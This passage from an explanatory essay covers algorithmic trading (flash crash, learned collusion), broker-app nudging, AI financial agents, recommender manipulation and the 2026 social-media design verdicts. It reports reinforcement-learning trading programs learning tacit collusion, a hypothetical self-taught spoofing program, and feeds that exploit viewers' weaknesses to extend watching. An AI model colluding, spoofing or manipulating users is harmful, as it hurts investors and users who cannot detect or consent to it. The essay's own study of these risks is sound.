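High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very quickly and avoid holding large positions, at first bought some of the E-mini contracts. By 2:41 they held about 3,300, according to the regulators' joint report, and they began to sell. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Their trades increased the volume, and the selling program sped up. The E-mini fell more than 5% in four and a half minutes.

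Traders who profit from price gaps between markets then bought the cheap futures and sold shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. Many automated systems stopped trading, leaving so few genuine offers that some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Buyers came back, and by 3 p.m. most shares were close to their earlier prices. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 of the most extreme trades.

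*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, compared high-frequency traders' E-mini trades on the day of the crash with those of the previous three days and found that their trading pattern did not change when prices fell. An earlier version of the study, by Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011), concluded that these traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse. The two findings are compatible because a program that quickly sells whatever it has just bought does little damage on a normal day, but adds to the selling when almost everyone else is selling too.

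In 2015, US authorities charged the London trader Navinder Sarao with using a program to place large sell orders that he meant to cancel, including on the day of the 2010 flash crash. This practice, called spoofing, makes other traders expect prices to fall. Sarao pleaded guilty the following year, though people still dispute how much his orders contributed to the crash. Spoofing is steering in the full sense, but Sarao planned it himself and used the program to carry it out.

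Some ordinary investors had placed stop-loss orders, which sell a holding automatically once its price falls to a chosen level. In such a brief crash, these orders could sell shares at a fraction of their usual price before the owner knew anything was wrong. Investors also took money out of US share funds for months afterwards, but Europe's debt crisis was frightening them at the same time, so it's hard to say how much of this the crash caused.

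A person chose the 9% rule and the program followed it, so the crash says little about AI.

### Cheaper trading on ordinary days

The first route also matters on days when nothing goes wrong. The usual measure of its effect on those days is the spread, the gap between the best price at which someone can buy a share right now and the best price at which they can sell it. If a share costs $20.04 to buy and sells for $20.00, someone who buys 100 shares and immediately sells them loses $4. With a one-cent spread, they lose $1.

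*Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2011) used a change at the New York Stock Exchange to study how algorithmic trading affects bid-ask spreads, a cost of trading. In 2003 the exchange began updating its quotes automatically, which made algorithmic trading easier, and it introduced the change for some shares before others. The paper compared the two groups and found that algorithmic trading narrowed spreads for large companies' shares, but the evidence for small companies was much less clear.

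This is stronger evidence about cause and effect than a single afternoon. But it is an average over mostly calm days, and an investor who has to sell during a panic needs buyers to still be there. The programs that normally keep spreads narrow were among those that switched off in 2010, so the same system can make trading cheap on most days and, on rare occasions, produce a collapse.

Lower trading costs can also lead people to trade more often. Barber and Odean (2000), in *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth*, found that the American households that traded most earned 11.4% a year between 1991 and 1996, while the market returned 17.9%. Much of that gap came from trading costs, which have since fallen a great deal, but a saver who trades ten times as often because each trade is cheaper may be no better off.

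### Programs that learn to collude

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) found in a simulated market that trading programs using reinforcement learning can learn to collude without communicating and without anyone intending it.

In the model, several informed traders get private information each round about a new asset's value and decide how much to trade. They trade alongside "noise traders", who buy and sell for reasons unrelated to that value, and investors who respond to the price but not to news. A market maker sets the price after seeing the total orders, and tries to keep both its pricing errors and its stock of unsold assets small.

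When an informed trader buys a lot of an undervalued asset, the price rises, which leaves less profit for all the informed traders. If they all trade less, they share a larger profit at other investors' expense, and prices reflect less of what they know. Dou and colleagues call the outcome collusive when the traders earn more than they would by competing and each could still gain for one round by trading more while the others hold back.

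Traders can sustain cautious trading with a price trigger. Suppose two cautious traders earn 12 each per round, two aggressive ones earn 9 each, and a trader who turns aggressive against a cautious rival earns 15. If the rival responds to a suspiciously large price move by trading aggressively for three rounds, turning aggressive earns 15 + 9 + 9 + 9 = 42 over four rounds, while staying cautious earns 48. The traders never need to talk, because each can watch the price for signs that the other has turned aggressive.

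Dou and colleagues replaced the informed traders with programs that used Q-learning, the method also used in the feed simulations. Each program received only the last price, the last asset's value and the current asset's value. It had no information about who its rivals were or how the market produced its profits.

The programs first tried actions at random, and aggressive trading did best against rivals doing the same. Once they all traded aggressively, it paid much less. Occasional experiments then showed that caution paid better after rounds with only moderate price moves. Cautious trading led to further moderate price moves, so the programs kept trading cautiously. After a large price move, aggression still paid better, and this served as the punishment.

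A price trigger works only if prices reveal what the traders did. When noise traders moved prices too much, or too few investors ignored news, the programs couldn't learn to use a price trigger. They often still colluded, because of a mistake in how they learned.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that an aggressive order earns 30 or loses 10 with equal probability, for an average of 10, while a cautious order earns 9 or 5, for an average of 7. The program starts with the correct averages and moves its estimate halfway toward each new result. After one loss, its estimate for aggressive orders drops to 0, so it switches to cautious ones. If it has stopped experimenting, it never places another aggressive order, and the estimate stays too low. A win would have raised the estimate to 20, but the program would then have kept placing aggressive orders, and later losses could have corrected it.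 When every program underestimates aggressive orders in this way, they all trade cautiously and all earn more.

Dou and colleagues call the first mechanism collusion through "artificial intelligence" and the second collusion through "artificial stupidity". Only the first looks like agency toward other traders, because those programs limit their own trading in response to how their rivals' trades move the price. The investors who lose out would find it hard to tell the two apart, and so would a regulator. Regulators applying US competition law look for communication or shared intent, and neither mechanism involves them.

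It is much less certain how far these results apply to real markets. The programs all use a simple learning method in a market with fixed rules, and they get as many rounds as they need. In *Artificial Collusion*, Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) examined earlier claims that Q-learning programs collude when they set shop prices, and saw no immediate reason for alarm. A firm might not let a program lose money for as long as this kind of learning takes. Fast trading weakens that objection because it offers far more rounds than shop pricing. But firms would probably train their programs in simulations first, and rivals may use different methods or change them every few months. A newcomer could also trade aggressively and take the profits the others had left. No one has shown that learned collusion of this kind has happened in a live financial market.

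### How much trading uses AI

Much automated trading follows fixed rules, so surveys of firms' AI use are a better guide than the volume of algorithmic trading. ESMA's *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026) covers 728 responses from the third quarter of 2025. The firms reported 836 uses of AI, including 10 in algorithmic trading, 3 in high-frequency trading and 2 in robo-advice. Most of the rest were for work such as drafting, summarising, translating and writing code. Firms classed 5% of the uses as highly autonomous, with no person in the loop.

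Fewer than 2% of the reported uses were therefore in algorithmic or high-frequency trading. This figure doesn't measure AI's share of orders, because a translation tool at a ten-person firm and a model that places a million orders a day each count as one use. The survey was also voluntary and not necessarily representative, according to Finance Magnates' *Finance Firms Keep 87% of AI Use Cases Internal*. Portugal and Malta supplied 44% of the responses, while only eight came from the Netherlands, where some of Europe's largest high-frequency firms are based.

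By contrast, Adrian (2026) says in *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability* that models already drive a large part of trading in shares, currencies and the most liquid government bonds, and that high-frequency strategies make heavy use of machine learning. He gives no figure for how much of that trading involves machine learning, but his description and ESMA's count could both be right if a few large firms use it intensively.

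In March 2026, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee found little evidence that firms were using advanced AI, such as complex deep learning or AI agents, in core trading and investment. According to the *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026*, one main reason was that firms considered these systems too hard to interpret and predict. The finding does not cover simpler machine learning, which may include much of what Adrian has in mind.

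By autumn, far more firms were using agents, but mostly not to trade. *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports on a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which about 100 firms completed in full. *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (凤凰网, 2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that 80% had deployed AI agents, but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy and fewer than a tenth expected agents to execute trades within the next year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own.

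The Bank's warnings are therefore mostly about future risks. In *Agents of change*, its deputy governor, Breeden (2026), said that agents responding in similar ways to the same triggers could amplify volatility when markets are under stress. The Bank is running simulations with Germany's central bank and the BIS Innovation Hub to learn which features of an agent's design produce herding. Breeden also raised the possibility of a market-wide "kill switch" to limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

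In November, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Financial Policy Committee, warned that trading agents could collude and threaten the supply of liquidity, as reported in Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026). Two weeks later, the Bank of England said in its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that recent incidents had shown how difficult AI agents are to control, both individually and in groups.

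Firms can be exposed to the same failure even when a person approves every trade. In the UK survey, outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important, and only 24% of firms said they understood third-party systems in depth. A faulty update from a supplier could make several firms miscalculate their risks at once, and they might all sell because of the error.

### What a trading model knows about people

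A feed needs a model of each user, but most trading models don't model each investor. They usually can't distinguish a pension fund's order from an individual's.

Software that executes large orders differs even more from a feed, because it does worse when others respond to its trades. Its designers therefore try to minimize its influence, whereas a recommender scores better when people respond to what it shows them.

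Trading models affect ordinary people mostly as a by-product. If a saver is frightened by a sudden fall in prices and sells a fund, the programs had nothing to gain from that person's fear in particular, so Russell's argument does not obviously apply to trading models.

Exceptions include spoofing, which works only if other traders react, and the programs in Dou and colleagues' price-trigger markets, which depend on their rivals' responses. But both target other traders, many of them programs, rather than trying to shape savers' tastes or beliefs.

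The by-products of trading models can still do harm, and they are harder to escape than a feed. A person can close an app or choose a chronological timeline, but a worker whose pension fund buys shares has to accept market prices, even if neither the worker nor the fund uses a trading model.

### Apps that prompt their customers

Brokers' apps resemble recommenders much more closely. Robinhood, an American broker that popularised commission-free trading, earns much of its revenue from trading firms that pay to execute its customers' orders. It therefore earns more when customers trade more often, just as a social network earns more when users keep scrolling.

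*Attention-Induced Trading and Returns* (Barber and colleagues, 2022) studied which shares Robinhood's customers bought between 2018 and 2020. Their buying was more concentrated than that of retail investors generally, with ten shares accounting for 35% of their net buying, compared with 24%. The shares they bought most intensely each day did 4.7% worse than expected, on average, over the next 20 trading days.

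Barber and colleagues found signs that the design of Robinhood's app influenced what its customers bought, though they think part of the explanation is that Robinhood attracts inexperienced people who chase whatever is in the news. The app's "Top Movers" list ranked shares by the size of their price change in either direction, so a share that had dropped 15% appeared above one that had gained 12%. Many other sites list winners and losers separately. Robinhood's customers bought heavily among both big winners and big losers, whereas other retail investors were less drawn to the losers.

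The list was the same for everyone and needed no prediction. It was closer to the download chart in the music experiments than to a modern feed. It would not be AI under the EU's definition.

A randomised experiment gives firmer evidence that small design choices can change how much people trade. The Ontario Securities Commission (2022), in *Digital Engagement Practices in Retail Investing*, gave participants money to invest on a simulated platform. Those who earned points for trading made 39% more trades than those who did not, although the points were worth almost nothing. People may be more careful with their savings than with an experimenter's money, so the effect on a real app could be quite different in size.

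Software that deals directly with investors can also help them. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising* (D'Acunto and colleagues, 2019) studied a tool that an Indian broker offered its customers. The tool calculated a portfolio that balanced expected return against risk, much as the formula for position size does, and customers could accept the suggested trades with a click.

Customers who had owned fewer than five stocks benefited most. Their portfolios became more diversified and less volatile, and their returns improved. Those who already owned more than ten stocks hardly diversified further, and they traded more without doing better on average. The tool also reduced some common mistakes in both groups, such as selling winners too early while holding on to losers.

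People who choose to use such a tool may differ from people who don't, so a simple before-and-after comparison could mislead. The broker's staff had phoned customers to offer the tool, and D'Acunto and colleagues compared customers who answered and adopted it with customers the staff called but couldn't reach. This comparison makes the result more convincing, though it comes from one broker in one country.

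The tool steered its users into holding shares they would not otherwise have bought. This served the interests of the least diversified users. The extra trading by everyone else is harder to defend, because a broker that charges commissions can gain from it even when the customer does not.

### A rule the SEC proposed and withdrew

In July 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed a rule to address conflicts of interest between firms and investors. It covered any technology that "optimizes for, predicts, guides, forecasts, or directs" investors' behaviour or results. A broker or adviser that used such technology with investors would have had to check whether it put the firm's interests ahead of the investors', and to eliminate any such conflict or neutralise its effect.

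Suppose a broker earns more from options than from ordinary shares, and its app learns that one customer trades options whenever it sends an alert about a falling share. Under the proposal, the broker would have had to stop the alerts from favouring its own revenue, for example by no longer optimising the system for revenue. Disclosing the practice in the terms and conditions would not have been enough.

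Brokers, fund managers and their trade associations objected strongly to the SEC's proposal. They said its definition was so broad that it could cover a spreadsheet or a retirement calculator, and that checking every such tool would be expensive and discourage firms from offering useful ones. They also argued that existing rules required brokers to act in customers' best interest when making recommendations, and that disclosure was the normal way to handle many conflicts of interest. Two of the SEC's five commissioners voted against the proposal.

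The complaint about spreadsheets was fair. But the proposal was broad largely because it defined the technology by what it does, and a rule covering only machine learning would have missed the Top Movers list. The SEC could have kept the functional definition and limited the duties to features that prompt customers to trade. Instead, after a change of leadership, it withdrew the proposal in June 2025 along with 13 others. Brokers' existing duties remain, but they apply mainly to recommendations, and it isn't always clear whether a list or an alert counts as one.

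### Agents that manage people's money

Newer AI systems could make decisions for people as well as prompt them. The FCA, which regulates UK financial firms, commissioned *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) to examine what this would mean for ordinary customers. The review describes five stages of delegation. At the first, a person asks AI to explain a savings account. In the middle, the AI draws up a plan for switching accounts and asks about the person's preferences. At the last, it moves the money within preset limits, and the person checks a record of what it did.

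One in five UK adults is already open to letting AI make financial decisions, and about 26% trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice, though few realise that the usual routes to compensation won't apply. The potential benefit of AI advice is large because many people now get no help. Only 9% use traditional financial advice, and £300 billion sits in accounts that pay little interest.

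Mills also warns that personalisation could allow "personalised manipulation" and prices that customers can't understand. Whoever controls the AI a customer talks to could decide which products the customer sees and in what order. Video recommenders shape choices in the same way, but with much less money at stake. For example, a firm that earned commission from one savings provider could have its agent rank that provider first, and a customer who had delegated the decision might never see the alternatives.

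The FCA may not be able to supervise such a firm, because it regulates particular activities and a general-purpose chatbot can influence financial decisions without clearly carrying out any of them. The first of Mills's seven recommendations is to secure and adapt the boundary of what the FCA regulates. According to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026), the FCA will review the boundary within three to six months. Mills also recommends that the FCA build its own AI tools to detect patterns across many firms, which supervisors would miss by looking at one firm at a time.

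JD Supra's *FCA Studying Impact of AI On Financial Services* notes that the FCA's review excluded trading between professionals, except for its effects on retail customers. But agents acting for savers could also cause problems in the market. If a million people each let an agent manage £5,000, and the agents rely on the same model, one change in the model's advice could move £5 billion out of a bank or fund in an afternoon. Even if each agent followed its customer's instructions correctly, the withdrawals could leave the remaining savers worse off.

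## Whether users would choose the outcomes they get

A system can steer people toward outcomes they are glad of, as the Indian broker's robo-adviser probably did for customers who owned few stocks. Feeds are harder to judge because people can keep watching and later wish they had stopped.

A viewer might open a video app intending to watch for ten minutes and stay for an hour. Nobody forces them to stay, but whether they choose the full hour depends on what counts as choosing. The app may also wrong them, depending on how it keeps them watching.

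### Influence, nudging and manipulation

The app influenced the viewer if they would have watched less with a different feed or no feed. Influence is the broadest of these terms and implies no criticism, since a friend's suggestion can have the same effect.

Persuasion gives people reasons they can weigh, and they usually know someone is trying to convince them. A video site would be persuading viewers if it told them that the next video answers a question raised in the current one. Autoplay starts the next video without giving them a reason to watch it.

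Autoplay is closer to a nudge, a term popularised by the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. A nudge arranges options so that people predictably pick one, without removing the others or changing what they cost. Autoplay does this by playing the next video unless the viewer taps to stop it. In 2017 the legal scholar Karen Yeung coined the term "hypernudge" for nudges that software keeps adjusting to each person, using data about them. A canteen that puts salad at the front nudges every customer the same way, while a feed that has learned which videos each viewer rarely turns off is a hypernudge. Yeung thinks the constant adjustment makes hypernudges much more powerful.

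The philosophers Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as intentional, hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how someone makes decisions. Hiddenness matters because people can't resist or consent to an influence they don't notice. Autoplay is hardly hidden, since the viewer can see the next video starting. It would fit the definition much better if the company found that people rarely leave in the middle of a series, and had the app start one just when this viewer usually leaves.

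Manipulation might also arise without anyone at the company planning it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) examines this possibility using the criteria of incentive, intent, covertness and harm. One example is a recommender that draws people into a long video series because they dislike abandoning something they have put time into.

A recommender rewarded for watch time may have an incentive to do this. It has intent, in this sense, if it can be understood as planning how its behaviour will affect its objective, whether or not it is conscious. A ranker that scores one video at a time barely meets this condition, but YouTube's REINFORCE model optimised over a period long enough to cover a viewer's whole evening. The objection that feeds don't plan far enough ahead to change someone's politics is therefore much weaker when the complaint is about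 a lost hour.

Covertness is difficult to measure because viewers may be wrong about how a feed works, and asking whether it influenced them encourages them to say yes. Harm depends on what they would have done otherwise. The extra fifty minutes probably hurt viewers who would have slept, but those who would have used a different app may have lost nothing.

Carroll and colleagues argue that someone who knows about an influence and accepts it is being persuaded, while someone who knows about it and doesn't accept it is being coerced. The claim about coercion doesn't fit a viewer who knows that autoplay keeps them up, resents it and watches anyway. By a definition the paper cites, coercion leaves a person with only one acceptable option, and this viewer can still close the app. The app openly exploits a weakness, which is neither coercion nor covert manipulation. Many complaints about compulsive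 design seem to be about cases like this.

According to the same paper, market manipulation has to be intentional to be illegal in the United States, but not in the United Kingdom. A trading program that learned spoofing by itself could therefore be harder to act against under US law.

### Three standards for what someone chose

Economists call what people's actions suggest they want their revealed preference. By this standard, the viewer chose to watch for the whole hour, because they could have left after any video and didn't. But the standard counts almost everything people do on a free app as chosen, even if they are half asleep, and it ignores the viewer's plan to stop after ten minutes.

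Another standard is what viewers say they want, but their answers depend on when someone asks. Before opening the app, a viewer may want to watch for only ten minutes. After forty minutes they may say they are enjoying themselves, and the next morning they may regret the whole evening. People also tend to give answers that sound respectable, such as that they would like more documentaries.

A third standard is what the viewer would endorse on reflection, when calm, informed about how the app picks videos, and aware of what else they could have done with the time. Vendrov and Nixon's "aligned" recommender is meant to meet something like this standard, under which the original plan can be the mistake. Someone who comes across a superb lecture in the ninth minute has a good reason to stay, and may still be glad the next day that they did.

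Nobody can observe reflective preferences directly, so researchers have to infer them. Carroll and colleagues suggest that Meta could ask people how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month and have its recommenders consider the answer. Meta could also ask people afterwards whether they approve of any change in themselves. The earlier question seems more reliable, because a feed that has changed someone's tastes may also have changed what they think of the change. Carroll and colleagues also point out that platforms have a conflict of interest, since some users would ask to spend less time on them.

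### How engagement misreads people

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, 2022) models a platform that learns only from users' behaviour. In the model, each user has an impulsive side and a considered side. If the next item tempts the impulsive side, the user continues, whatever the considered side would prefer. Otherwise, the considered side decides. The platform sees that the user continued but not which side was responsible.

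A simplified version shows the problem. Suppose the viewer's considered side values each of the first ten minutes at 3 points and later minutes at 0. Every minute also costs 1 point, because the viewer could have done something else. After the tenth minute, temptation carries the viewer through each further minute with probability *p*, so the expected overrun is

*p* / (1 − *p*) minutes

With *p* at 0.80, the viewer watches for 4 extra minutes on average. The ten planned minutes are worth a net 20 points and the extra minutes subtract 4, which leaves 16. The table compares this feed with three possible changes to it.

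| Feed | Minutes the considered side wants | *p* | Average minutes watched | Value to the considered side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 0.80 | 14 | 16 |
| Better videos | 20 | 0.80 | 24 | 36 |
| More tempting videos | 10 | 0.95 | 29 | 1 |
| Much more tempting videos | 10 | 0.98 | 59 | −29 |

All three changes increase viewing, so all three would look like improvements in an A/B test of watch time, but the test would rank them in exactly the wrong order. The last feed would rank first because people watch it for almost an hour, even though, on reflection, they would rather not have opened the app.

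In the model, a user whose considered side foresees this outcome stays away, and viewing drops from 59 minutes to zero. Platforms therefore have some reason to care about more than watch time, and a system like Kuaishou's, which rewards return visits, might detect the problem. But users will stay away only if they foresee the overrun and find it easy to leave.

The model also assumes that the user's considered side is the one whose judgement counts. That is reasonable for someone who keeps missing sleep, but less so for someone whose considered side disapproves of all entertainment. A platform couldn't tell from watch time alone which kind of user it had.

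### What users say about their feeds

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Smitha Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's ranking with what users said they wanted. In February 2023, they collected the top posts from the ranked and chronological feeds of about 800 users and asked the users about each post. Users slightly preferred the ranked posts overall, but didn't prefer the political posts the algorithm selected. Of those political posts, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% of political posts in the chronological feed.

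This evidence is more direct than a general opinion poll because people were judging actual posts. Users liked the ranking's choices overall, but there was a mismatch in politics. That fits the suggestion by Epstein and colleagues that the algorithm treats angry replies as a sign of interest.

Milli and colleagues also re-ranked the posts by users' stated preferences. This reduced anger and hostility toward political opponents, but it seemed to reduce how much people saw from the other side. A feed that gives people what they say they want could therefore make them more comfortable but less informed about their opponents.

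Another way to learn what people want is to let them restrict their own future behaviour. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song gave some of the roughly 2,000 American smartphone users in their study an app for setting daily time limits. Access to the limits reduced use of social media and similar apps by about 16%, though people with no self-control problem would have little reason to set them. The economists also paid some participants to cut their use for a few weeks. Use stayed lower after the payments ended, which suggests that it is partly habitual.

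They combined these results in an economic model and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, or about 19 minutes of an average hour. So the viewer who planned ten minutes and watched sixty is an extreme case, and most use would continue even with perfect self-control. The estimate depends on the model, and the participants had volunteered for a study of phone use. It also covers whole apps, so it doesn't separate the effect of the ranking from that of messages, notifications or having a phone within reach.

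Evidence on regret is weaker. *Beyond Algorethics* (Machidon, 2025) cites a 2021 project in which Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, asked volunteers to report YouTube videos they regretted watching. The project found that recommendations were responsible for a disproportionate share of these videos. But the volunteers had signed up to report regrets, and people should regret fewer of the videos they search for because they already have some idea of what they will get.

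In a 2026 poll, 46% of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26% algorithmic ones, according to YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*. Among the heaviest users, 38% preferred chronological feeds and 44% algorithmic ones. Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026) interprets the YouGov data as a sign that heavy users adapt to the algorithm and even learn to appreciate it.

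They may have, but people who already liked algorithmic feeds would also tend to spend more time on them. Age could explain part of the pattern too, since Sky TG24 reports a strong link between age and the preference for chronological order. One poll can't separate these explanations.

The split also affects what platforms learn. Suppose 10 of every 100 users watch for three hours a day and the other 90 watch for twenty minutes each. Each group watches 30 hours a day, so a company that maximises total viewing time gives the 10 heavy users as much weight as the other 90 combined. The company could then read its data as strong support for a feed that most of its users would vote against.

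### Why people stay

Defenders of platforms can reply that actions are better evidence than polls. Nobody has to use Instagram, and most participants in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment had been using X's ranked feed even though they could have switched to the chronological one. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* that Meta and other companies have repeatedly said users claim to prefer a feed without an algorithm but engage less when given that kind of feed.

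The drop in engagement could mean that chronological feeds were worse, or that ranked feeds kept people for longer than they wanted. In the worked example, switching from the most tempting feed back to the original would cut viewing by three-quarters and leave the viewer better off.

X's ranked feed was also the default, and people often keep a default without thinking about it. Carroll and colleagues give the example of organ donation, where many more people register if the form signs them up unless they opt out, even though few of them would have strong feelings about the form's wording. Some people who use a ranked feed surely prefer it, but the share who keep it is larger than the share who prefer it.

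Leaving a platform altogether is harder, because its value depends on who else is there. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues tested this with more than 1,000 American college students in their 2023 working paper, *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. Students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks while others kept using it, and $47 to give up Instagram, so by the usual measure both apps were worth a good deal to them. Yet they would have paid an average of $28 to have everyone at their university, including themselves, leave TikTok, and $10 to have everyone leave Instagram.

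These answers are consistent because a student who quits alone misses the jokes, invitations and gossip, but there is less to miss if everyone quits. So staying can be sensible for each student even when most would prefer that the app didn't exist. That seriously weakens the argument that people would leave if they were unhappy.

But it gives little evidence about recommenders in particular. An app with a purely chronological feed could trap people in the same way if their friends were on it. The results also come from students, who may feel more pressure than older adults to be where their friends are.

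### Controls, defaults and instructions

One remedy is to let people correct the feed. In December 2025, Instagram began showing US users the topics it had inferred from the Reels (short videos) they watched, and letting them ask for more or less of each. This can help someone whose feed is full of a subject they no longer care about. It does little for the viewer who lost an hour, who may have liked every topic and only wanted to stop sooner. A time limit addresses that problem more directly.

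Controls also have to work. In 2022, Mozilla tested YouTube's buttons with more than 20,000 volunteers and found that "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, while "Not interested" prevented only 11%. YouTube has changed since then, but outsiders still need tests like this one because they can't tell how well a button works by looking at it.

Hutchinson wrote in September 2026 that Australia's government was moving ahead with plans to make social media algorithms opt-in, so that people would get a chronological feed unless they asked for a ranked one. EU law already requires the largest platforms to offer an option without profiling, but users have to find it and switch. If most people keep the default, as they seem to, Australia's approach would affect far more people than the EU's.

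A chronological feed from accounts someone follows also runs out, which gives the viewer a place to stop. Chronological order wouldn't work on an app where most videos come from strangers, because the newest uploads from millions of unknown accounts would be nearly useless. On Facebook and Instagram in 2020, chronological feeds contained more posts from untrustworthy sources, so users may not like everything these feeds show them.

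If most Australians then stayed on the chronological feed, that wouldn't prove they preferred it, for the same reason that staying on the ranked feed doesn't prove much now. A better test would have people try each feed for a few weeks and then choose, with neither preselected.

A more ambitious approach would let users tell a recommender what they want in ordinary language. In *The Moral Case for Using Language Model Agents for Recommendation*, Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues argue that current recommenders rely on surveillance, concentrate power and compromise users' agency. They propose that language model agents could match people with content while better respecting their privacy and autonomy.

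The viewer could tell such an agent, "Ten minutes of cooking videos, then stop", which no combination of clicks can express. The agent could also follow a longer-term wish, such as learning Spanish, even when it conflicts with what the viewer tends to click on late at night. But after ten minutes the viewer may ask for twenty more, and the agent would have to decide whether this is a change of mind or the lapse that the first instruction was meant to prevent.

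Who runs the agent matters at least as much. A platform that earns money from viewing time would have a reason to interpret instructions loosely. An independent agent would need access to the platform's posts, which the platform may refuse. The proposal is a moral argument for building such systems, and showing whether people are happier with what they get would require experiments.

### What the 2026 design cases decided

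American courts took up compulsive design in 2026, mostly in cases about children. The plaintiff in the first Los Angeles trial, a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M. or Kaley, said she started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial, according to Colorado Public Radio's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (2026). Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) reports that on 25 March the jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta to pay 70%.

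In Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026), jurors answered yes to seven questions, finding that Meta had been negligent in designing or operating Instagram, that it had failed to warn users adequately of a danger to minors, and that each failure was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M. They gave the same answers about YouTube. The form had no questions about whether the apps had manipulated her, whether she was addicted, or whether she had chosen to keep watching.

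Jurors also had to decide whether Meta "knew or should reasonably have known" of the danger, which is effectively a lower bar than actual knowledge. Hollingsworth LLP's *The 2026 Social Media Verdicts and What They Mean for Tech Companies* (2026) describes the jury as finding that the companies had knowingly designed dangerous products, which goes further than the jurors' answers on the form.

The verdict is even less conclusive about recommenders. Section 230, a federal law, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The judge therefore told jurors they couldn't hold a company liable for "recommending any third-party content" to K.G.M. (Calvert, 2026, *Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict is Troubling*). Jurors could still consider features such as Instagram's infinite scroll and YouTube's autoplay.

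R Street Institute's *What K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms Means for Liability and Free Speech* says that the plaintiffs' case also covered recommendation systems that keep selecting material to hold attention, and Platformer's *Can you have child safety and Section 230, too?* lists recommendation algorithms among the features at issue. But the instruction makes it hard to treat the verdict as a finding against ranking, because a ranker, though a design feature, only chooses which of other people's posts to show.

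Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) argues that design can't be separated from content, because an endless feed of paint drying would hook nobody. That is a good reason to doubt that infinite scroll does harm by itself. But it could still add to the effect of interesting videos, which might hold people for less time if the feed stopped after each one.

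Calvert collects other objections. The legal scholar Erwin Chemerinsky points out that television series and novels use cliffhangers to keep people watching and reading. The columnist George Will thinks the case treats people as having too little responsibility for their own behaviour, though that argument is less persuasive for a six-year-old. The *Wall Street Journal*'s editorial board notes that K.G.M. had been exposed to domestic abuse, which can make mental illness more likely. The jury could accept this and still find against the companies, because a substantial factor doesn't have to be the only cause.

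In June, Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused Google and Meta a new trial, finding substantial evidence of harm from Instagram's design "regardless of any of the content found on that platform" (Godoy, 2026, *Google and Meta denied new trial in youth social media addiction case*). Meta has since appealed (Associated Press, 2026, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*). A higher court may disagree about Section 230 or free speech, and the jury's verdict doesn't bind the courts hearing more than 10,000 similar claims by individuals.

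Hollingsworth LLP describes two other decisions that are easy to confuse with this one. On 24 March, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a case about misleading consumers over child safety and failing to protect children from predators. In April, the highest court in Massachusetts ruled that Section 230 didn't block the state's claim that Meta's platform was addictive to teenagers. The court let the claim go ahead without deciding whether it was true.

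Settlements have since kept several cases from reaching a verdict. In August, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states, ending a trial in Oakland in its second week. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* that the proposed terms for minors include a "hard cap" on daily use, pauses, and no push notifications during weekday school hours. These measures deal directly with the lost hour, but by limiting what children can do rather than finding out what they would choose. The second Los Angeles trial ended during jury selection, when Meta settled with a plaintiff and then, on 2 November, Snap settled with two, according to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* and its earlier report on Meta.
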